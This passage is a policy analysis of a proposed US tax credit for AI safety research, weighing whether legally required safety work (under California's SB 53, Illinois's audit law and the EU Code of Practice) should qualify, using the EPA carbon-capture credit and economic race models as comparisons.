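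Anthropic already keeps a voluntary safety policy alongside its compliance framework, and an exclusion would pay other developers to copy this arrangement.

Developers can cut only so much from their frameworks. SB 53 requires a framework to cover ten subjects, and from 2027 New York will require developers to describe their approach "in detail". A developer that spends billions of dollars on models may also decide that $2 million isn't worth the bad publicity of deleting a safety promise. Still, the incentive to promise less would be strongest for the developers that could promise the most extra testing.

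### Would they oppose stronger laws?

Excluding legally required work from the credit would also cost a developer money whenever a legislature made its voluntary work compulsory. Suppose a developer spends $60 million a year on voluntary safety work, and a new law requires $20 million of that work. The developer has no new work to do, but it loses $4 million a year in credit. Over the ten-year life that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed for its credit, the loss is worth about $31 million today at 5 percent interest.

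The American AI laws passed so far mostly require what leading developers were already doing. Such a law costs a leading developer little and makes less careful rivals catch up, so the developer may well support it, as Anthropic supported SB 53. But if the credit excluded legally required work, a law covering $40 million of the developer's existing work would cost it $8 million a year in lost credits. If the credit included required work, the developer would receive the same amount before and after the law passed, so it would have no tax reason to oppose the law.

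The $8 million would not decide the position of a company that sees its rivals' carelessness as a serious danger, but it might sway one that was close to neutral. It would also pay for a lot of lobbying.

### Can a credit make a strict duty easier to impose?

In 2024 the EPA relied on a tax credit to justify a strict rule for power plants. The rule was based on carbon capture, which removes carbon dioxide from a plant's exhaust so the company can store it underground. Section 45Q of the tax code gives companies a credit for storing it.

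The EPA required coal plants that planned to keep running past 2038 to cut their emissions per unit of electricity by 88.4 percent by January 2032. It based this figure on capturing 90 percent of the carbon dioxide, though plants could make the cut by any method. The most heavily used new gas plants faced a similar requirement.

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to consider cost when it sets such standards. Jenks and Dewey (2024), in *EPA's Final CO2 Standards for the Power Sector*, explain that the agency judged carbon capture affordable partly because of the section 45Q tax credit, which a plant could claim for the first 12 years of operation. EPA's *Carbon Pollution Standards for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants* (2024) says tax incentives let companies "largely offset the cost" of carbon capture. The agency estimated the rule's compliance costs at $19 billion from 2024 to 2047, compared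 with $270 billion in climate benefits and $120 billion in health benefits.

If Congress had excluded legally required capture from section 45Q, the EPA could not have counted the credit in this way and would have found it harder to call the cost reasonable. The EPA's use of the credit is the best precedent for the claim that paying for mandated work makes stricter mandates possible.

The rule did not last. In June 2025, under a new administration, the EPA (2025) proposed to reverse its finding that the cost was reasonable. The 2024 estimate had assumed that coal plants would run at 80 percent of their capacity and that the capture equipment would work perfectly whenever they ran, but coal plants had averaged only 42 percent in 2023. A plant that runs about half as much captures about half the carbon and earns about half the credit, but it still has to pay for the equipment.

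On 14 September 2026 the EPA (2026) repealed most of the rule and proposed to drop every remaining greenhouse gas standard for power plants. It projected savings of $310 billion. CBS News' *EPA to eliminate limits on climate pollution from power plants* (2026) predicted immediate legal challenges.

The carbon capture tax credit remained available after the mandate was repealed. Obey (2026), in *IRS extends CCS credit safe harbor, as EPA targets GHG reporting rules*, reported that a month before the repeal, the IRS had extended a temporary way of claiming the credit. Companies can therefore still earn it for carbon capture that the rule would have required and that is now voluntary.

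The credit also left other obstacles in place. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank, the length of carbon dioxide pipelines in the United States has barely changed since 2013 despite the credit, because companies struggle to get permits. CATF and NRDC (2025), two environmental groups, report that the utility American Electric Power successfully tested carbon capture from 2009 to 2011 but never built it at full scale, because state regulators would not let it charge customers for the cost without a federal requirement. A subsidy could have replaced that requirement only if it had covered the whole cost.

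State legislators writing AI laws do not have to prove that a duty is affordable, as the EPA had to, but a credit could still weaken opposition. If a required outside evaluation costs a developer $5 million, a 20 percent credit cuts the cost to $4 million. But developers may also object to the delay or to giving outsiders access to an unreleased model, which a credit would not address. Illinois passed its audit requirement without a credit, so a credit would probably make such laws only modestly easier to pass.

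### Would companies expect payment for every new duty?

A government that pays companies to meet one legal duty may find it hard to refuse payment for the next. Congress gave companies tax relief for pollution equipment in 1969, for cleaner diesel in 2004 and for newer coal plants in 2005. An AI developer could cite its own credit as a precedent and argue that a new test should wait until Congress agrees to cover it.

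The diesel case suggests that legislators can resist this, because Congress gave large refiners nothing and they still had to comply.

A second danger is that opponents of an AI safety law could use the cost of the credit as an argument for repealing the law. When the EPA repealed the power plant rule, a fact sheet from the EPA (2026) listed among the savings the billions of dollars that Americans would no longer spend on tax credits for storing carbon dioxide. If a new AI safety law required $20 million of work a year from each of eight developers, a 20 percent credit would cost the Treasury $32 million a year, which opponents could count as savings from repeal.

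The credit's expiry may also cause trouble. A coal plant that began capturing carbon in 2032 would have run out of section 45Q credits in 2044, but the rule set no such end date for the duty to capture. If an AI developer's required safety work cost $20 million, a 20 percent credit would reduce that to $16 million, and the developer's cost would rise by a quarter when the credit lapsed. The developer would then have good reason to ask legislators for either a new credit or a weaker law.

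Three states and the EU have already imposed safety duties on developers without paying for them, so legislators have not needed the help an inclusive credit would offer so far. The credit could also create a new expectation of payment for such duties.

### Should incentives come before mandates?

Arbel argues that incentives help prepare for later mandates. Regulators don't yet know enough to write good safety rules, partly because scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable, so a company can mistake progress in capability for progress in safety. Subsidised research could produce better benchmarks and people who know how to use them. Courts could also adopt the practices this research establishes as the standard of "reasonable care", which they use to decide whether a company was negligent.

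He gives two examples of safety practices that preceded regulation. Volvo began fitting three-point seat belts in all its cars in 1959, but the United States did not require belts in new cars until 1968. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the industry set up its own body to promote safety norms before regulators required them.

The two examples show that voluntary practice can lead to law, but not that a subsidy would speed this up, because neither involved a tax credit. SB 53 is a closer example because it made an existing voluntary practice compulsory, but that also happened without a credit.

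If the credit excludes mandated work, it may give developers a reason to resist the mandates it was supposed to lay the groundwork for. When a developer invents a good test and publishes it, a legislature may then require the test, and the developer can no longer claim the credit for running it. Arbel says that incentives "foreclose nothing", meaning that governments remain free to regulate later, but resistance from developers would make that less certain. Including mandated work removes this reason to resist, but each new mandate then costs the Treasury more.

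His argument still supports paying for new research more than for required tests. Regulators would learn much more from a better way to detect deception than from running last year's test on this year's model, and developers subject to SB 53 must already publish summaries of their risk assessments.

### Who pays for whose law?

If the federal credit covered legally required work, taxpayers across the United States would help pay for duties that California, Illinois and the EU imposed. Suppose the Illinois audit costs each of eight developers $1 million a year and qualifies for a 20 percent credit. The Treasury would pay $1.6 million a year. About 4 percent of Americans live in Illinois, so its residents would pay about $64,000 of that. Illinois legislators could double the cost of the audit, and their own voters would pay very little of the increase.

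They can already do this to some extent, because most of the developers' shareholders and customers live elsewhere. The credit mainly changes which outsiders pay. But developers have a strong interest in opposing wasteful requirements, and they have somewhat less reason to argue for a cheaper audit if they bear only 80 percent of the cost. Federal taxpayers, who would cover the rest, are unlikely to lobby in Springfield.

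There is also a case for the federal government sharing the cost. A test that stops a model from helping with a biological weapon protects people in Texas as much as people in California. If California pays for safety and the whole country benefits, the state may require too little. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Governor Newsom described the act as a blueprint for other states while no comprehensive federal framework existed. If Congress agreed with him, it might be willing to pay part of the cost.

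The current White House's AI Action Plan called for curbs on state regulation. If the credit covered work required by state law, Congress would be paying companies to obey laws that the administration wants to restrict.

The case for a credit is weaker when European law requires the safety work, because American voters have no say in that law and the tests are partly a cost of selling in Europe. The tests also protect Americans, since developers sell much the same models on both continents. But a credit for them would give American developers an advantage over European rivals that don't receive one, which is the kind of trade distortion the polluter-pays principle was meant to prevent. The general American research credit excludes research done abroad, but that would not solve the problem, because a developer can run a test for the EU in San Francisco.

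Excluding mandated work would prevent states from increasing the credit's cost to the federal government, but it would let them decide which safety work the credit covers. Whenever California made a voluntary test compulsory, developers would lose the federal credit for it.

### Could cheaper safety lead to more risk?

Subsidising pollution control can increase total pollution even if every company becomes cleaner. The economists William Baumol and Wallace Oates described this problem in *The Theory of Environmental Policy* (1975). Suppose ten factories each emit 100 tons. A subsidy leads each factory to cut its emissions to 90 tons, but it also makes the business more profitable, so two more factories open. Total emissions rise from 1,000 tons to 1,080. A tax on emissions would also make each factory cleaner, but it would discourage new factories by making the business less profitable.

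The carbon capture credit has an effect of this kind. CATF and NRDC quote the EPA's 2024 finding that it gives plants a "strong economic incentive to increase utilization", to 80 percent of capacity or more. If a coal plant cuts its emissions per unit of electricity by 88.4 percent but goes from 42 to 80 percent of capacity, its total emissions still fall by 78 percent. But at Petra Nova in Texas, according to the EPA, the equipment treated only part of the exhaust and captured about 36 percent of the unit's emissions at full load. If a plant with that capture rate increased its output by the same amount, its emissions would rise by 22 percent. The effect on national emissions also depends on which other plants run less.

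The total risk from AI depends on how many models developers release and how dangerous each one is. A credit for voluntary safety work may encourage more releases, but it also makes each model safer. If a developer would have done legally required tests anyway, a credit for them doesn't make any model safer, so any additional releases it encourages add to the total risk.

This effect is probably tiny for the largest models, but it could matter more for cheaper versions. If a version costs $20 million to build and $5 million to test, a 20 percent credit on testing would cut the total cost by 4 percent.

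Competition between developers creates another risk. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race in which each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Let *x* be the computing power that a developer spends on performance and *y* the amount it spends on safety. Its performance *p*, and the odds *s* that it does not cause a disaster, are:

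- *p* = *B* × *x*^β
- *s* = *A* × *y*^α ÷ *p*^θ

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, while α and β measure how quickly more computing power improves the results. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize if nobody causes a disaster, and everyone suffers a loss if somebody does. In one version any developer can cause a disaster, and in another only the winner can.

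When developers are identical, cheaper computing makes disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β. For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, θ is 2, and a developer doubles the computing power it uses for both safety and performance. The added safety work multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by about 1.4, but the better performance halves them. Odds of 9 to 1 fall to about 6.4 to 1, so the chance of avoiding disaster drops from 90 to about 86 percent.

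The results for subsidising a single developer are less intuitive. A huge subsidy makes the outcome very safe, because rivals can't keep up and the subsidised developer can be careful without falling behind. With a smaller subsidy, a rival may cut corners to catch up. Jensen and colleagues find that a disaster often becomes more likely when the subsidy goes to a developer that thinks safety is only somewhat harder to achieve than its rivals think it is. Subsidising the more cautious developer is better than subsidising its rivals if the rivals think safety is almost effortless and if only the winner can cause a disaster.

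These results come from computer calculations for selected values, not mathematical proofs. They also concern a subsidy for all computing power, which in most of the paper's examples is a 50 percent discount for one developer. A safety research credit would cut only the price of *y*, so it should help safety more directly. But a developer might also spend more on performance, because winning is worth more when a disaster is less likely.

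A credit for a fixed amount of mandated work would have no effect in this model, because the developer would receive the same sum whatever it did next and the model's developers are never short of money. In practice, a developer short of cash might spend the credit on more chips, so it would act much like a subsidy for computing power. But the $8 million credit in the earlier examples is 0.4 percent of a $2 billion investment, far less than the discounts in the paper, so any effect on the race would probably be small.

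Jensen's summary of the paper, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, suggests that subsidies tied to what a developer does, such as a discount for passing a safety audit, are "probably much better" than simply changing prices. But if the audit only checks compliance with the law, a developer that already complies can collect the discount without doing anything more to improve safety.

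## How could a credit separate required work from extra work?

Suppose a developer pays outside experts $10 million to evaluate a new model, when a $6 million evaluation would have satisfied the law. The developer would have spent the $6 million even without a tax incentive. If Congress creates a 20 percent safety research credit, it could treat the $10 million in at least six ways.

| Rule | Credit on the $10 million | What the company must prove | What the tax authority must know | How a company could game it |
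|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude all mandated work | Nothing | No law required the evaluation | Which projects the law requires | Split one evaluation into a "required" contract and a "voluntary" one |
| Include all mandated work | $2 million | The money went on safety work | What counts as safety work | Relabel product testing or legal advice as safety work |
| Pay half the rate for mandated work | $1 million if the whole evaluation counts as mandated, $1.4 million if only $6 million does | How much of the work the law required | Which work the law requires | Move costs into the full-rate category |
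| Include mandated work for small firms only | $2 million for a small firm, nothing for a large one | Its size, counting affiliates | Revenue and ownership | Stay just under the limit, or move the work to a small company |
| Credit early compliance | $2 million before the duty takes effect, nothing afterwards | When it finished the work | When each duty begins | Claim for ordinary preparation, or lobby for a later start date |
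| Credit only the cost above the legal minimum | $800,000 | What a lawful evaluation would have cost | The same figure | Understate the minimum, or pad the rest |

The credit can add safety here only by making the $4 million of extra work cheaper. That work costs the developer $3.2 million after the credit, whether the credit covers all the safety spending or only spending above the legal minimum. Limiting the credit to spending above the minimum reduces the Treasury's cost from $2 million to $800,000. A blanket exclusion also saves the Treasury money, but it removes the incentive because the developer pays the full $4 million for the extra work.

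The developer might get around a blanket exclusion by splitting the work into two contracts, one for a $6 million evaluation and another for $4 million of "additional research", and claiming an $800,000 credit on the second. To stop this, the tax authority would have to decide whether the second contract was really separate, which is close to deciding what the legal minimum was.

Paying half the rate for required work gives developers less to gain from these disputes. If required work earns no credit, a developer gains $200,000 for every $1 million it moves from "required" to "voluntary". If required work earns a 10 percent credit, it gains $100,000. But the Treasury then pays $600,000 towards the evaluation that the developer would have bought anyway.

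A size limit is the easiest restriction to check, since tax authorities already know a company's revenue. But Congress would still have to choose another rule for large developers.

### Why is the $6 million hard to establish?

In theory, crediting only the cost above the legal minimum is the best of the six rules. But applying it requires knowing how much it would cost to meet that minimum, and there may be nobody who knows.

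The cost of a required audit is on the invoice, but a developer would have to work out the required cost of an evaluation under Europe's rules from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). If the $10 million evaluation took 50 days at $200,000 a day, a tax inspector might treat the Code's guide of 20 business days, or $4 million, as the required minimum. The credit would then apply to the remaining $6 million and come to $1.2 million.

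But the Code also calls for state-of-the-art methods of drawing out a model's abilities, and for testers as skilled as the people who might misuse it. If the likely attackers are professional hackers, 20 days may be far too short. The European Commission also lists repeated runs under different conditions among the ways to show that a result is accurate, so the third and fourth runs of a test could be either required or extra. Its glossary defines "appropriate" measures as ones that may "go beyond the state of the art", which means that even a newly invented test could be required.

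Records that developers must keep for Europe could reduce disputes over which work was required. Companies that sign the Code agree to record why they chose any method they use to show compliance. Congress could make these records a condition of the credit and treat any test in them as required. A developer would then have to choose between using a test to satisfy the AI Office and claiming the credit for it. This rule would determine which tests count as required, but not how much of a single large test was necessary.

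Instead of trying to determine the true minimum, a technical agency could publish a fixed amount for each kind of test, say $6 million for an outside evaluation of a frontier model. The credit would cover spending above that amount. If the law actually required $8 million of work, the Treasury would overpay by $400,000, but the developer's incentive would be unaffected because its next dollar of testing would still earn a 20-cent credit.

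The floor should be a fixed dollar amount rather than a percentage of spending. If the rules treated 60 percent of the cost of every evaluation as required, the developer would again receive $800,000 on its $10 million, but the next dollar it spent on testing would earn only 8 cents of credit.

A fixed floor has its own weaknesses. Developers could combine tests of two models into one claim so that the floor applied only once. A developer planning a careless $3 million evaluation would also get no credit for raising its spending to $6 million, although the public may gain most from that kind of increase. An agency worried about weak compliance could set the floor lower. With a $3 million floor, the careless developer would earn credit for every improvement, while the developer in the example would receive $1.4 million.

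### When is the same test required?

The legal minimum also differs between developers. In the table, each hypothetical developer hires outside evaluators before releasing a model more capable than its last one.

| Developer | Does it have to hire them? |
|---|---|
| Trained the model with more than 10^26 operations, has $5 billion in revenue, sells in Europe and signed the Code | Yes, under the Code it relies on to meet the AI Act |
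| The same, but refused to sign the Code | Unclear, because it can propose another adequate way to comply |
| The same size, sells only in the United States, promised outside evaluation in its framework | Yes, under SB 53 |
| The same size, sells only in the United States, promised only to consider outside evaluation | No |
| Used 3 × 10^25 operations, has $100 million in revenue, sells in Europe and signed the Code | Yes, under the Code |
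| The same smaller developer, but sells only in the United States | No |

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI, IBM and more than a dozen others as signatories, but its safety chapter matters only to those whose models pose systemic risk. A tax inspector could therefore learn little from a signature alone about which safety work a company must do. If the credit excluded only work that a statute names, a signatory could argue that nothing in the voluntary Code was mandatory and claim for all of it. A better rule would treat as required any work that the developer uses to meet its duties under the AI Act.

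According to METR, signatories should bring outside evaluators back at least every six months after releasing their most capable models. An evaluation after three months might therefore be extra work, or it might be the six-month evaluation done early.

The European Commission also exempts a model from outside evaluation if it is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier "reference" model. One condition is that the new model scores at most negligibly higher on simple tests of dangerous abilities. A developer could claim the exemption, run the evaluation anyway and collect the credit for voluntary work. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it was exempted from. An evaluation could therefore be voluntary when the developer files its tax return and become legally required later. The tax rules would need to set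 a date for deciding whether work counts as required, and the simplest is probably the day the developer signed the contract for it.

### Whose law should count?

Congress could count only federal law, all American law, or any law that binds the company.

If the exclusion counted only duties under federal law, it would exclude almost nothing today, because the duties come from the states and Europe, and the $10 million evaluation would earn the full $2 million. Counting federal and state law would exclude evaluations that a state requires but still give a credit for those that only Europe requires. Counting every law would give rivals different credits for the same work. If two developers each bought the $10 million evaluation, and only the one selling in Europe had a duty to spend $6 million of it, that developer would receive $800,000 and its rival would receive $2 million.

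That difference follows from the purpose of the credit, even if it looks unfair. Without the credit, the developer selling in Europe would still have spent the $6 million, while its rival might have spent nothing. If the aim is to buy extra safety work, every law that binds the claimant should count as a requirement, whichever jurisdiction passed it.

The main disadvantage is that California or EU legislators could then change what the federal credit covers. Congress could limit this by naming the laws that count and updating the list every few years. Companies would know which work qualified, but the Treasury would pay for newly required work until the next update.

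Even with a list, a developer could change which of its tests count as required by sending a letter to a state agency. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which rewrote the bill in May, lets a developer comply by following an approved federal standard, which can be a guidance document. Federal guidance is normally optional, but once the developer tells Illinois that it will follow the guidance, failing to do so violates the state's act. The developer can later withdraw that declaration.

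Congress could also override the state acts, which would leave little on the list beyond Europe's duties. CSIS says the US government's stated goals include a federal framework that could do this. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that leading AI executives met President Trump on 30 September to endorse a federal approach based on self-regulation.

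### Should a company's own promises count?

The law requires developers to keep the promises they make in their frontier AI frameworks, and Illinois will be able to fine them up to $1 million for the first broken promise and up to $3 million for later ones. The promised work is therefore mandated by the usual definition. But if the credit excludes that work, developers have a reason to promise less.

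There is a good argument for treating these promises as voluntary, since the developer chose them and can later rewrite them. A promise to spend $10 million a year on outside evaluation binds the developer only while the promise stays in its framework. A credit could affect whether the developer makes the promise and whether it keeps the promise when it sets next year's budget.

On this view, the legal minimum is what the statute requires of every developer of that kind, and anything a company adds to its own framework is extra. If the $6 million duty in the example came only from the developer's framework, the credit would rise from $800,000 to $2 million. Most of that money would pay for work already planned, as is true of any credit for voluntary work, but the developer's promise would still be enforceable.

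Congress could give the credit for promised tests only if the developer specifies in its framework how long they will last, who will run them and what access the testers will have. A developer could claim the credit for committing to a 50-day evaluation with access to the unprotected model, but not for writing "we consult third parties where appropriate". This would give developers a financial reason to make promises that an outsider can check. They might still promise only tests they had been running for years, so the condition would improve enforcement more than it would increase testing.

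### Repairing the previous-year rule

Americans for Responsible Innovation would give its 25 percent credit only to a developer that spends more on safety research than it did the year before. When a new duty takes effect, a developer can earn the credit while cutting its voluntary work.

Suppose a developer spends $40 million on voluntary safety research in 2027. In 2028 a new law requires it to do $6 million of additional work, and it cuts its voluntary research by an eighth, to $35 million. Its total spending rises to $41 million, so it passes the test. If the new costs qualify as safety research, it collects a $10.25 million credit despite the cut.

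Developers can do this only once for each duty, because the required spending becomes part of the next year's baseline. But New York's act takes effect in January 2027 and Illinois's audit rule a year later, so they could do it in two consecutive years.

The credit could add the cost of the new duty to the baseline. The developer would then have to spend more than $46 million in 2028 to earn the credit, so its $41 million would not qualify. This works when all the required work is new, but developers already did much of the work that AI laws require.

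Suppose the developer spent $4 million in 2027 on tests that become compulsory in 2028, and full compliance costs $6 million. The law then forces only $2 million of new spending. If the developer maintains its other $36 million of research, it will spend $42 million. If the full $6 million were added to the baseline, the developer would have to spend more than $46 million to earn any credit, which would penalize it for starting early.

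A better repair is to apply this year's law to both years and remove the required work from each.

| | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Total safety spending | $40 million | $42 million |
| Work that the 2028 law requires | $4 million | $6 million |
| Spending that counts for the test | $36 million | $36 million |

The developer would qualify as soon as it spent one more dollar on voluntary research. The same method works if the law is repealed. If repeal came in 2029 and the developer changed nothing, all $42 million of its work would be voluntary that year. Comparing that with the $36 million of voluntary work in 2028 would show a $6 million increase, even though the developer's total spending hadn't risen. Applying the 2029 law to both years gives $42 million for each, so the developer gets no credit for the repeal.

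This fix affects only whether the developer qualifies. If the developer then spent $1 million more on voluntary research, the credit could still cover its whole $43 million, including the required $6 million, unless Congress also excluded required work from the spending the credit covers. The tax authority would also need to know the legal minimum for two years instead of one. A published minimum would make that manageable, provided the agency used the same one for both years.

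### Credit for complying early

Paying companies to meet a duty before it takes effect avoids some of these problems, because the authority mainly has to check when the work was finished rather than how much of it the law requires. European state aid rules generally require the company to finish at least 18 months before the duty takes effect, and an older rule required a year. Neither period fits the coming AI duties well.

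| Duty | Takes effect | Finish date, 18 months early | Finish date, one year early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's yearly audit | 1 January 2028 | 1 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| EU rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | 2 June 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| EU rules for high-risk AI in products | 2 August 2028 | 2 February 2027 | 2 August 2027 |

Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026, five days after the 18-month date. An early-compliance credit for the audit would need a much shorter lead time, perhaps six months, which would give developers until 1 July 2027.

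The credit should pay for finished audits rather than any spending on audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) advises developers to start preparing well before the first audit, and Levi and colleagues note that the delay gives them time to build compliance programmes, so developers will spend money in 2027 with or without a credit. Cooley also warns that regulators could use audit reports to look for violations, so a developer might prefer a private practice audit protected by legal privilege. To earn the credit, a developer should have to publish a summary and a redacted report, as Illinois will require from 2028.

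Only the audit would really be done early. Illinois also postponed its framework requirement until 2028, but California already requires a framework and New York will from January. A developer that published one in 2027 could claim early compliance with Illinois law for work that two other states required.

A 20 percent credit would affect one-off and yearly costs very differently. If a yearly audit costs $1 million, a developer that adds one in 2027 spends an extra $1 million, of which the credit covers $200,000. But a maker of hiring software that sets up a €330,000 quality management system a year early mostly brings forward a cost it would pay anyway. At 5 percent interest, that costs about €16,000, plus €71,400 for an extra year of maintenance. A 20 percent credit on the system and the extra maintenance, €401,400 in total, would be worth about €80,000, nearly the whole €87,000 cost of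 acting early.

An early-compliance credit should use the deadline that applied when the company committed the money, because lawmakers can postpone deadlines, as Europe's did. Before July 2026, the rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, so a company that finished on 1 June was two months early. The new regulation, which Cooley reports came into force on 27 July, postponed the deadline and left the same company 18 months early, though it had done nothing more. If the credit used the later deadline, companies would have one more reason to lobby for delay.

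A company may also be unable to show in 2027 that it has complied, because neither it nor a tax inspector can be sure what full compliance involves until the EU's missing technical standards are published. The authority could approve a claim provisionally and pay it once the company shows that its system meets the final standard, but a start-up short of cash would gain little from such a late payment.

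### Could Illinois's audit reports reveal the legal minimum?

The audit reports that Illinois will require from 2028 would help the tax authority if they also showed how much work the law required.

As designed, the reports probably won't separate required work from extra work, because the Illinois General Assembly doesn't require them to include what any test cost or what a cheaper lawful version would have looked like. A clean report on the developer in the example would confirm that $10 million was enough, but it wouldn't show that $6 million would also have been enough.

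Comparing audit reports might help a little. If one developer passed its audit with a $6 million evaluation, a rival with a similar model would have trouble arguing that the law required less than it did, or that its own minimum couldn't be known. But auditors measure each developer against that developer's own framework, so two developers with clean reports may have had very different duties.

The law firm Cooley expects auditors to judge model safety and whether safeguards work, but the research group METR expects them to check only procedure, which fits the text of the act better. The tax authority could still learn from a procedural audit which tests a developer had promised and whether it ran them, which would be useful if Congress paid only for specific promises.

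The IRS would need the full report because the published copy may leave out trade secrets and security details, and Illinois receives a redacted version too. The state requires the developer to keep the full report until five years after it retires the model, so Congress could require any company claiming the credit to give it to the IRS.

Congress could also ask the auditor for a separate statement listing each test, its cost and whether any law required it. According to WilmerHale, California, Connecticut and Virginia have created state-recognised AI auditing frameworks that include independent verification organisations, which might also be able to provide this statement. The developer would want the auditor to read the law leniently, because a lenient reading makes a finding of compliance more likely and also lowers the legal minimum, which increases the credit. Illinois forbids developers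 to make an auditor's pay depend on the audit's results, and a federal rule would need to extend that ban to the tax statement. Using different firms for the audit and the tax statement would be safer still.
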